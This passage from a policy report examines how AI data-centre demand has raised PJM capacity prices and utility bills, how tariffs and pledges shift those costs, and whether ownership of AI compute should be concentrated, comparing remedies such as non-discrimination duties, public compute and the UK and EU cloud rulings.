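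Some forecasts, however, have been too low. In the summer of 2025, large loads exceeded their forecasts by 12% in Dominion's part of Virginia and by 14% around Chicago, while in three other areas the expected loads did not appear at all. In November 2026, consumer advocates and the monitor asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it had removed data centres from the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). They argued that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily.

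Prices have also risen because new power plants are slow to come online. Lahvis and colleagues cite a study in which gas projects waited an average of 7.4 years between applying to connect and having an agreement in force. The cost of a new gas plant has risen from about $1,100 per kilowatt in a 2022 estimate to as much as $3,000. If developers had been able to build quickly, the same data centres would have raised prices much less. Data centres are also partly responsible for the cost of turbines, since they place many of the new orders.

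Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, put more of the blame on PJM. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, rebuilt the model that PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy. They conclude that the model undercounts the capacity of existing plants by about 3.8 GW, because it leaves out how much better turbines run in cold air and how much owners have spent to protect plants from winter failures. They estimate that correcting this would have saved $6.7 billion in the 2025/26 auction, with PJM buying only 14 MW less. SemiAnalysis sells access to its own energy model, so it has an interest in showing that PJM's is poor.

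For that auction, the monitor attributes $9.3 billion to data centres and SemiAnalysis attributes $6.7 billion to bad modelling. These estimates add up to $16 billion, more than the entire auction cost, but they could both be right. When supply barely covers demand, removing any one source of pressure lowers the price sharply, so several causes can each account for most of the increase. The monitor's figure is best read as what buyers would have saved without data centres, and it can't be added to the figures for other causes.

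The calculation also keeps the plants' offers unchanged. After years of lower prices, some old plants might have closed, which would have pushed the price back up. The exact number of billions is therefore uncertain, but the jump in prices is very hard to explain without data centres.

### Sending the bill to the data centres

Bowring proposes taking data centres out of the ordinary auction. Those that can't arrange their own new supply would buy it in a separate auction, under 15-year contracts. Other customers would then neither pay the higher price nor carry the risk that the data centres never open.

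PJM plans an emergency purchase of supply and hopes to charge the large loads that are driving the shortfall (PJM, 2026). FERC approved only part of the original plan in September 2026 because of concerns about who would pay, according to *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’* (Howland, 2026). In late October, PJM filed a new version that changes how it divides the costs and how much credit the buyers must show. It hopes to start the purchase on 1 March 2027 (PJM, 2026).

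PJM can't bill data centres directly. It charges utilities and other suppliers, and state regulators decide how those companies recover the money. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* that PJM has acknowledged the plan will succeed only if states protect their retail customers. Boswall and colleagues found in August that no state had yet passed the necessary policy. Under the plan they examined, contracts could run until 2043, and plants would collect payment whether or not the expected demand arrived. If it didn't, households could be left paying for the plants.

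### Tariffs for large loads

States have more control over the wires channel. A *tariff* is a utility's published schedule of prices and conditions, and many utilities now have a separate one for large loads. These tariffs mainly address the risk that a utility builds for a data centre that then opens late, uses less power than planned or closes. They usually require a minimum monthly payment, a contract of ten years or more, a deposit or guarantee, and a fee for leaving early.

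AEP Ohio, the utility that serves the Columbus area, stopped taking new data-centre requests there in 2023 because its transmission lines could not carry the load. In July 2025 Ohio's utility commission approved a tariff that requires new data centres larger than 25 MW to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they signed up for, even if they use less. This requirement lasts for up to 12 years, including a four-year period in which demand builds up. Developers must also show that they can afford these payments, and they owe an exit fee if they cancel.

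A data centre that signs up for 100 MW but draws only 60 MW therefore pays for 85 MW. At an illustrative $8 per kilowatt per month for delivery, its minimum bill is $680,000 a month, or about $8.2 million a year.

Developers' requests for power from AEP Ohio fell from about 30 GW before the tariff to about 13 GW after it. Some of the dropped requests may have been for real projects that moved to states with easier terms, but such a large drop suggests that many were speculative or duplicates. The remaining 13 GW is still far more than most utilities supply to all their customers.

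AEP Ohio delivers power but doesn't generate it, so the tariff's minimum payments only protect other customers from paying for unused grid equipment. The payments don't reduce PJM's capacity price, which those customers also pay.

### Deposits and smaller companies

The terms that protect households are easiest for the richest companies to meet. On the same illustrative terms, a neocloud that wanted 300 MW would owe minimum payments of about $24.5 million a year, or $196 million over the eight years after the build-up period. If the utility required security for half of that total, the neocloud would have to provide $98 million in cash or guarantees. As with nuclear contracts, a hyperscaler's credit rating might exempt it from providing security.

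Epoch AI's cost estimates put a data centre of that size at roughly $11 billion, so the deposit is less than 1% of the total. A neocloud that already has its financing can probably pay it. The timing is harder for a start-up, which may have to provide the money years before it has a building, chips or customers to borrow against. A hyperscaler can also afford to reserve capacity in several places and choose among them later, while a start-up may have to commit to one.

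Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft backed a less strict proposal during the Ohio case, so there is little sign that they saw the tariff as a way to keep competitors out, though it may still do so. Regulators could reduce this effect by letting small companies pay their deposits in stages as the utility spends money on the connection. Other customers would still be almost as well protected.

### Two promises to pay

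On 4 March 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other data-centre companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price increases caused by the companies' demand. Bowring says they can't keep this promise under PJM's current rules. A company can pay its own bills in full and still raise everyone else's, because it isn't billed for its effect on the auction price.

Google makes a more specific claim about the 890 MW of uprates it is supporting at Constellation's reactors, which Corio writes will come "at no cost to other ratepayers". This is probably true of the uprates themselves, because Constellation is paying for the work and has no captive customers to charge if it costs more than planned.

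The claim is much weaker if it is meant to also cover Google's data centres. Any data centre that Google opens in PJM before the uprates are finished adds to demand in a market that is already short of supply. Once all the uprates are running, they could offset roughly 890 MW of Google's demand. The 2,700 MW that Google is buying from Constellation's existing plants won't lower the auction price, because it adds no new supply.

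Corio also expects Google's agreement with Georgia Power to bring customers about $900 million in benefits. The uprates there add about 96 MW, which would generate about 15.6 million megawatt-hours over 20 years. The benefit would be about $57 per megawatt-hour, close to what the electricity itself might sell for. Customers could gain that much only if Google bore nearly all the cost or the uprates saved money elsewhere on the system, so a regulator needs to check the figure before anyone relies on it.

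Oracle says its offer to take part of the output of Point Beach, in Wisconsin, would absorb about $300 million of rising energy costs for more than a million customers, World Nuclear News reports. That is less than $300 per customer in total. The offer depends on approval from the Public Service Commission of Wisconsin.

Whether customers would gain depends on the cost of replacing the power that Oracle takes. If the price of electricity from Point Beach rises to $90 per megawatt-hour and the utility can replace it for $70, customers save $20 on each megawatt-hour that Oracle buys. If the replacement costs $100, they lose $10. Oracle is also developing a large data centre at Port Washington, in the same state, which will add to demand. The commission would need to compare customers' bills with and without the whole arrangement, since the $300 million covers only one side of it.

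### How a large customer can lower bills

Many of a utility's costs, including those of its wires, stay much the same however much electricity it sells. A new customer that pays a share of them can leave less for everyone else to pay, but only if it pays more than the costs it adds. Suppose a utility has yearly costs of $1 billion and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, at an average of 10 cents each. If a data centre buys another 2 billion kilowatt-hours and adds $100 million of costs, the average falls to about 9.2 cents. If it adds $300 million instead, the average rises to about 10.8 cents.

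There is evidence for this effect. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, led by Ryan Wiser, found in 2025 that states where demand grew fastest between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price increases. In North Dakota demand rose by almost 40%, partly because of data centres, and the average price fell by about 3 cents per kilowatt-hour after inflation. In Virginia demand rose by 14% and the price fell by about a cent.

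These are averages over all customers, and they can fall simply because big users, who pay lower rates, make up more of the total. The period also ended before PJM's capacity price jumped. Many grids had spare capacity in those years, so a new customer added little cost.

In PJM, total transmission costs rose by 8% in 2025, but because demand grew too, the cost per megawatt-hour rose by only 4.5%, to $18.53. Without the growth in demand, the same spending would have come to $19.16, so spreading the cost saved customers at most 63 cents per megawatt-hour. The cost of capacity rose by $9.48 per megawatt-hour that year. Where the grid has plenty of power plants, a data centre that covers the costs it creates may well lower its neighbours' bills, but in PJM at present, the shortage of capacity adds many times more to bills than spreading transmission costs saves.

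### The local votes of November 2026

Voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres on 3 November 2026, by CNBC's count. Most of the measures proposed restricting construction in some way, and voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents' main complaints included utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

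A local ban on data centres can keep out the noise and the turbines, and it spares the local utility from building wires for a customer that might leave. It gives much less protection against higher capacity prices. A town in PJM that turns away a data centre will pay almost the same price for capacity if the developer builds it in the next county instead.

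## Who should control access to computing capacity

Voters can reject a data centre, and regulators must approve the rules for connecting one to the grid. Once it is running, the company that owns the chips decides who may use them, and it doesn't have to publish a waiting list or explain a refusal.

### How cloud providers ration chips

Cloud providers ration chips partly by price. Rental prices rose about 30% in early 2026, so a fixed budget buys about 23% less compute. At illustrative rates, a university laboratory with $1 million a year could rent about 46 chips around the clock at $2.50 an hour each, but 35 at $3.25.

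Higher prices did not make the largest customers buy less. In May, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic was about to double its quarterly compute spending from $3 billion to $6 billion, and by the third quarter Anthropic was spending almost $10 billion. Epoch AI also suspects that Anthropic pays SpaceX well above the usual rate for the Colossus data centres. Anthropic had still expanded those agreements by October, so capacity was evidently still scarce. However, contracts this large are a poor guide to the hourly rate small customers pay.

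Large customers also reserve capacity years ahead, so customers without reservations bear most of a shortage. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft run to 2033 or later. Suppose customers have reserved 90,000 of a cloud's 100,000 chips, and everyone else wants 5,000 more than the 10,000 that remain. The shortage equals 5% of the cloud's chips but half of those available without a reservation.

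Some providers allocate computing capacity to their own models first, as Microsoft acknowledged in January when it kept new chips back from Azure. Half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, but Epoch AI points out that this half also runs the Gemini models Google sells to companies. Outside customers running their own software must therefore get less than half of the total. A provider can also favour a customer in which it owns shares, or one that has promised to spend billions.

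None of these methods takes account of what the chips are for. A laboratory that tests models for dangerous abilities competes on the same terms as a company that generates advertisements, and usually has less money.

### The safety case for few owners

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) makes the best-known case for governing AI through its hardware. Akimitsu summarises the reasons: compute is detectable because large data centres are hard to hide, excludable because a supplier can withhold it, and quantifiable because inspectors can count chips, and its supply chain is very concentrated.

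People often extend an argument about the companies that make chips to the companies that own the chips. The premise is that nobody can train a frontier model without a very large cluster. If only a few companies own such clusters, they can check who their customers are, refuse the dangerous ones and cut off a model that is causing harm. A government then has only a few companies to supervise.

Kryś and colleagues explain that this control could also matter after training, because most of the chips that can run an open-weight model for many users are in large data centres. Authorities could intervene there even after the model had spread.

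The argument is weakest where it moves from large sites to few owners. A large data centre is visible to satellites whoever owns it. The July 2026 survey of very large AI data centres found just over 60 operating or under construction, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission already supervises 94 reactors with many owners. A well-funded regulator could probably supervise several dozen data-centre companies. It could also ask Nvidia and the other chip designers to report every large sale, which would work equally well with five buyers or 500.

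Five owners are also too few to cover everyone who could train a powerful model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. An H100 running at 40% of its rated 16-bit speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ a second, so the training time on 10,000 of them is:

*10²⁵ ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days*

At the end of 2025, companies other than the five hyperscalers owned computing capacity equivalent to about 5.8 million Nvidia H100 chips, enough for 580 clusters of 10,000 each. Few owners could train the newest frontier models, which need far more compute than the EU's legal threshold. But a government that supervised only the hyperscalers would miss many models that the EU already considers risky.

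Owners' checks on customers may not be good enough either. Kryś and colleagues judged in 2025 that identity checks and the monitoring of customers' workloads were developing too slowly. A developer could also spread its work over several clouds so that no provider saw all of it. Concentration would help here, since five companies can compare records more easily than fifty, but competition authorities might worry that the companies would also use this contact to coordinate on other matters.

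The largest owners of computing capacity also train frontier models. Google can check a start-up that rents its TPUs but can't independently check Google DeepMind, so any rule that relied on owners to police the users of their chips would need somebody else to inspect the owners.

Large companies have the money for better security, which is a fair argument for concentrated ownership. Supporters can also argue that a government wanting every leading developer to pause at the same time would have fewer companies to persuade. But the ease of arranging a pause depends more on the number of developers than on the number of cloud providers, since two developers could use chips from twenty providers.

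To justify keeping ownership concentrated, supporters would have to show that it helps providers catch something a reporting rule for all large clusters would miss. A record of hyperscalers finding and stopping dangerous training runs would be good evidence, especially if a smaller provider had then accepted the same customers.

### The case against few owners

Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, describes the danger as "private governance". A cloud company's contracts and technical decisions can work like public rules, even though the people they affect had no vote on them. He considers the risk greatest when people need the service, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can review them.

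Compute can meet all four conditions during a shortage. If one provider refuses a developer, every other cloud may be full, and the developer normally has no right to see the waiting list or to appeal.

The next step in the argument is that control over such an input leads to power elsewhere. On politics, Akimitsu cites the economist Luigi Zingales (2017), who argued that market power gives a company both the means and the motive to seek political influence, which it can use to protect its market power. Some evidence of this in cloud computing comes from smaller British providers, which complained that the largest ones have unfair access to politicians and senior civil servants, according to Tech Policy Press. The smaller providers are not neutral, since they compete with those companies for public contracts.

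Marciniak points out that academics without industrial-scale compute can study small models but can't reproduce or challenge what companies claim about large ones. Free cloud credits help, but they may steer researchers towards topics that suit the provider's platform. When the United States began piloting its national AI research resource in 2024, Microsoft contributed $20 million of credits for its own cloud. Some researchers whose work could embarrass a hyperscaler may therefore depend on one for computing capacity. Marciniak asks whether universities have enough compute to test companies' claims independently, but does not claim that they have a right to unlimited compute.

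For rivals, the danger is foreclosure, especially during a shortage.

A government could also use the same few companies for its own purposes. Akimitsu draws on the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), who described how states with authority over the central points of a network can cut off opponents and collect information about everyone who passes through. A government with authority over five cloud companies could order them to stop serving a terrorist group, but it could give the same order about a foreign hospital or a domestic critic. The safety case depends on being able to cut off access quickly and effectively, and its opponents worry about who will control that power.

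Relying on a few companies is risky even when none of them abuses its position. A Microsoft outage from 12 to 14 November 2026 disrupted government services, healthcare, schools and policing (Kirkwood, 2026, *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*).

Defenders of the present structure can argue that five hyperscalers and many neoclouds compete, so a customer treated badly by one can try another. This argument is good when there are spare chips, but poor during a shortage or when a government has given all the providers the same order. Having more owners would not necessarily remove political influence, because small companies can lobby through a trade association.

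Much of the case against concentrated ownership is still about what could happen. Marciniak says that concentration does not in itself violate rights, and he uses his examples to show how harm could occur rather than to measure it. To show actual harm, critics would have to document cases such as a researcher who lost access after publishing an unwelcome result and couldn't get chips elsewhere. Such cases are hard to find while providers keep their refusals private, so requiring providers to record their reasons would help both sides.

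A government could meet many of the concerns on both sides by requiring anyone with a cluster equivalent to more than 10,000 H100 chips to register it and check their customers, and by giving customers a right to appeal a refusal. These rules would apply however many owners there were, and would probably secure most of the safety benefit without protecting the hyperscalers from competition. They would not stop a government from misusing its own powers. Preventing that depends more on courts and constitutions than on the structure of the cloud market.

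### What each remedy would change

| Remedy | What it would change | What it would leave as it is |
|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination duty | Rivals' prices, terms and place in the queue | The number of chips |
| Easier switching | The cost of leaving a cloud | Whether another cloud has room |
| Limits on exclusive deals | How much capacity one customer can tie up | Which customers can pay most |
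| Separating clouds from model developers | The provider's motive to favour its own models | Its motive to favour its largest customers |
| Publicly owned compute | Who owns some of the chips | Chipmakers' output |
| Reserved share for research | Who uses a fixed part of each cloud | Access for commercial rivals |

**Easier switching** between cloud providers is the remedy that authorities have pursued furthest, but it helps AI developers the least. Cloud companies have traditionally charged *egress fees* when customers move data out. At an illustrative $90 per terabyte, moving 1,000 terabytes costs $90,000. Renting 10,000 chips for a month at $2.50 per chip per hour costs $18 million, 200 times as much. Egress fees can keep a business with a large database and a small computing bill from switching, but they matter little to a developer that needs 10,000 chips and has trouble finding a cloud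 with that many available.

**Limits on exclusive deals** would have mattered more in 2023, when OpenAI depended on Microsoft alone. Developers now use several clouds, and contracts tie up capacity mostly through large reservations and minimum payments. A regulator could limit how long these contracts last or require customers to release chips they aren't using. But cloud companies borrow against long contracts to build data centres, just as power companies do to build or restart reactors. If the limits were too strict, companies would build less and the shortage would last longer.

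**Separation** would make Google's cloud and Google DeepMind independent companies. The cloud would no longer gain when Gemini took customers from Claude, so it would have little reason to delay Anthropic's chips. DeepMind would have to rent compute as OpenAI does. This is the only remedy in the table that removes the conflict of interest instead of policing it, but it could have serious drawbacks, because Google designs its chips and models together. An independent cloud would probably still serve its biggest customer first.

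**Public compute** gives some chips to an owner with aims other than profit. A government has to buy them from the same manufacturers as everyone else, so while TSMC's production lines are full, most of the chips it gets would otherwise have gone to another buyer. Public compute therefore changes who gets computing capacity much more than it changes the total supply, which may be what the government wants.

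A government can also subsidise private users. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models a developer that sells access to its AI model to two competing companies, which pay to adapt it with their own data. In this setting, subsidising compute benefits consumers only if compute and data preparation are already fairly cheap. Policies that strengthen price competition between the two companies benefit consumers only if those costs are high. Price competition can harm consumers because lower margins give the companies less reason to improve their products. Policies that help consumers compare quality always benefit them in the model.

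This result is a reason to doubt that compute subsidies would do much for consumers after the 2026 price increase. But the model has a fixed number of companies, so it can't show whether a subsidy would help a new company enter the market, which is often the purpose. In a real shortage, subsidised customers may also bid up the price of the same chips.

**A reserved share for research** would be very large by academic standards, even at 1% of the hyperscalers' capacity. The five hyperscalers owned about 14 million H100 equivalents (H100e) at the end of 2025, so 1% would be roughly 140,000. On Epoch AI's estimates, a year's use of one H100e costs the owner about $9,000, including the building and electricity. The reserve would therefore cost about $1.3 billion a year, less than 0.2% of what four of these companies plan to invest in 2026. Choosing who gets the computing time is the difficult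 part. If the cloud companies chose, their critics would still depend on their goodwill, so an independent body would have to allocate it.

**A non-discrimination duty** would require a provider to offer rivals the same terms as its own divisions and partners. This could conflict with the safety checks described above. A provider that must serve everyone can't turn away a suspicious customer, but if it may refuse customers on safety grounds, it can use safety as an excuse to refuse a competitor. The law would need to state the grounds for refusal, and someone other than the provider would have to settle disputes.

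### Where the authorities stand

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority concluded in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft have significant market power in cloud services, where each has up to 40% of British spending. It found that egress fees, technical barriers to using several clouds together, and Microsoft's software licences limit customers' choice. Microsoft charges Amazon and Google much more for some of its business software than it charges customers of its own cloud, which makes the software expensive to run elsewhere.

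The inquiry recommended that the CMA consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let it impose binding rules on their cloud businesses. In March 2026 the CMA instead accepted voluntary steps, listed in its *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026). The companies agreed to drop egress fees for British customers who are switching, for at least 180 days, and to lower the fees for those using several clouds. They also agreed to connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's. The CMA wrote that the effect on customers' choice "remains to be seen".

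Kip Meek, who chaired the inquiry, told The Stack that the decision was sensible and pragmatic, and that voluntary steps reduce the risk of unintended consequences. But Simon Hansford of Civo, a smaller cloud company, warned that such promises are "difficult to enforce". The promises gave British customers some of what EU customers will get anyway, because the EU's Data Act abolishes switching charges from 2027.

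By the CMA's first progress check in October 2026, AWS and Microsoft had dropped the switching fees and begun connecting their data centres to rivals', starting with Google's. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*, reports that the CMA now wants them to make it easier to manage logins across clouds and to move whole systems between providers. The regulator will report again in spring 2027. It is also keeping a full investigation of the cloud market under review, according to Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026).

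The CMA has gone further on Microsoft's licences. In October it proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in business software, and it must make a final decision by 13 February 2027 (CMA, *Proposed decision*, 2026). If it confirms the proposal, it could stop Microsoft from charging rival clouds more for the same software. This would be a kind of non-discrimination duty, and easier to apply than one covering chips, because Microsoft can copy software at almost no cost.

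The EU has chosen binding rules. On 8 December 2026 the European Commission made Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure the first cloud "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a law that imposes special duties on the largest digital platforms. The companies have six months to comply. The Commission's reasons, given in *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, include their leading position for nearly two decades and the technical features that make it hard for customers to leave. It added that heavy investment in AI is reinforcing that position.

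The DMA normally applies to services whose user numbers exceed set thresholds. Cloud companies had escaped it because they sell mostly through business contracts, which makes individual users hard to count, so the Commission had to investigate their market position instead. Kirkwood explains that the two clouds' main duties concern moving data continuously to another provider and switching between software services within a cloud. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

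*EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Amazon plans to challenge the decision in court and Microsoft objects to the Commission leaving out Google. Microsoft's objection has some force for AI, because Google owns more AI compute than either Amazon or Microsoft, despite having less cloud revenue.

These duties could help a European company move its database, but they don't entitle it to any computing capacity. A separate Commission investigation into whether the DMA suits cloud computing is still open, and it is probably the best opportunity to add rules on capacity.

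American authorities have done less to change access to compute. An FTC staff report (2025) on cloud companies' partnerships with AI developers raised concerns about access to chips but imposed no duties. *FTC reportedly investigating OpenAI, Anthropic over potential consumer risks* (Deutscher, 2026) describes an inquiry reportedly under way in September 2026, which concerns possible harm to consumers rather than access to computing capacity. US decisions would matter most because American companies own most of the world's AI compute.

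### Public compute beside the hyperscalers' fleets

Governments have built or proposed several public systems for AI research. The table converts them to H100e and compares them with some private fleets.

| Fleet or programme | H100e |
|---|---|
| Google, owned at the end of 2025 | About 5,000,000 |
| OpenAI, in use at the end of 2025 | About 1,740,000 |
| Five planned European AI gigafactories | 500,000 to 1,250,000 |
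| Colossus 1, rented by Anthropic | About 300,000 |
| US national research resource, as proposed in 2023 | About 48,000 |
| JUPITER, Germany | About 24,000 |
| Isambard-AI, United Kingdom | About 5,400 |

In April 2025 the European Commission announced a plan for up to five gigafactories with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and a €20 billion fund to help pay for them. The table's lower figure assumes chips as fast as an H100, and its higher figure assumes chips two and a half times as fast, like Nvidia's next generation. Even the higher figure is less than the computing capacity of the Google TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 alone, which was equivalent to 2 million H100s. Private companies are meant to provide much of the money and will expect to use or sell much of the capacity, so researchers would get only part of it.

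The American figure comes from a federal task force's January 2023 proposal to spend $2.6 billion over six years. The four largest corporate investors now spend that much in little more than a day. If all the money went on computing at $9,000 per H100e a year, it would pay for about 48,000 H100e for the six years.

Britain aims to expand its public AI research compute twentyfold by 2030. That means growing about 1.8-fold a year over five years, but the world's AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. Unless private growth slows sharply, the public share will shrink even if the government meets its target.

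Public systems can be useful without matching Google's, because checking a model takes much less compute than creating one. At $9,000 per H100e per year, a country could run 10,000 of them for about $90 million a year. That would let its scientists study the best open-weight models in detail, or train a model at the EU's risk threshold in a month, but not build a competitor to Claude or GPT. Many small countries could afford this, but they would still have to find a seller during a shortage and comply with American export controls.

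Renting computing capacity avoids the wait for hardware. India's government subsidises time on privately owned chips and chooses who gets the subsidy. By late 2025, its national AI programme offered researchers and start-ups about 38,000 processors at roughly ₹65 (less than $1) per processor per hour.

Hosting a hyperscaler's data centre gives a country limited control over the computing capacity inside it. The host may get tax revenue and some power to regulate the site, but the owner decides who uses the chips, and the owner's home government can give it orders. American companies have built many data centres in Europe, but Kirkwood reports that European providers had only 15% of the continent's cloud market in 2024.

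Volunteers could also pool their own machines. Kryś and colleagues mention Folding@home, a project that used volunteers' computers to simulate proteins and had about 280,000 graphics processors at its peak. They warn that this number doesn't translate directly into AI training, where chips have to exchange far more data. For now, pooled home computers are more useful as a check on the power of large providers than as a substitute for those providers.

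### A non-discrimination duty in a full cloud

Suppose a cloud provider has 100,000 chips, all in use. Its own AI division uses 50,000, a developer with a long-term contract uses 30,000, and smaller customers share the other 20,000. A rival developer asks for 20,000 at the standard price.

If the duty requires equal terms only when the provider has spare capacity, a provider with none can lawfully give the rival nothing. It could keep doing so for years by assigning every new chip to its own division.

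A stricter duty could require the provider to divide its chips among all users in proportion to their demand. Total demand is now 120,000 chips, so each user would get five-sixths of what it wants. The rival would receive 16,667 chips, with 8,333 coming from the provider's division, 5,000 from the developer with the contract and 3,333 from the smaller customers. The provider would have to break its contracts, and small companies that had done nothing wrong would lose capacity to a large one. Few courts would order this, and doing so would deter most customers from signing long contracts.

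Applying the duty only to new chips is more practical. Suppose 40,000 arrive next year. The provider's division asks for all 40,000, and the contracted developer and the rival ask for 20,000 each. Dividing the chips in proportion to the requests gives the division 20,000 and the other two 10,000 each. But if the division doubles its request to 80,000, it gets 26,667 and the others get only 6,667 each. A regulator could discourage inflated requests by making everyone pay for what they ask for, but this would deter the rival much more than the division, because the division pays its own parent company.

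An auction has a similar flaw. When the company's own division bids $5 an hour for a chip, the money stays inside the company, so the real cost is the rent the company could have charged someone else. If all the winners pay the same price, a high internal bid also raises the price the rival pays.

The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has dealt with a similar problem over access to transmission lines. In 1996 it ordered utilities to carry other companies' power on the same terms as their own, but let them reserve capacity for expected growth in their existing customers' demand. By 1999 it had concluded that utilities still had opportunities to discriminate, and it encouraged them to hand control of their lines to independent regional operators such as PJM.

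A cloud version would put the provider's AI division in the same queue for new chips as every other customer, and an independent body would run the queue. The provider would have to publish how long each type of customer waits and justify any capacity it kept for itself. In the example, the rival would get about 10,000 chips next year, half as many as it wanted immediately.

The provider would also get fewer of the chips it paid for, so it might order fewer or put them in data centres that it doesn't rent out. Meta already keeps most of its compute for its own use, so a duty that applied only to rented capacity would barely affect it. If other companies did the same, the rival could end up with fewer chips than without the duty.
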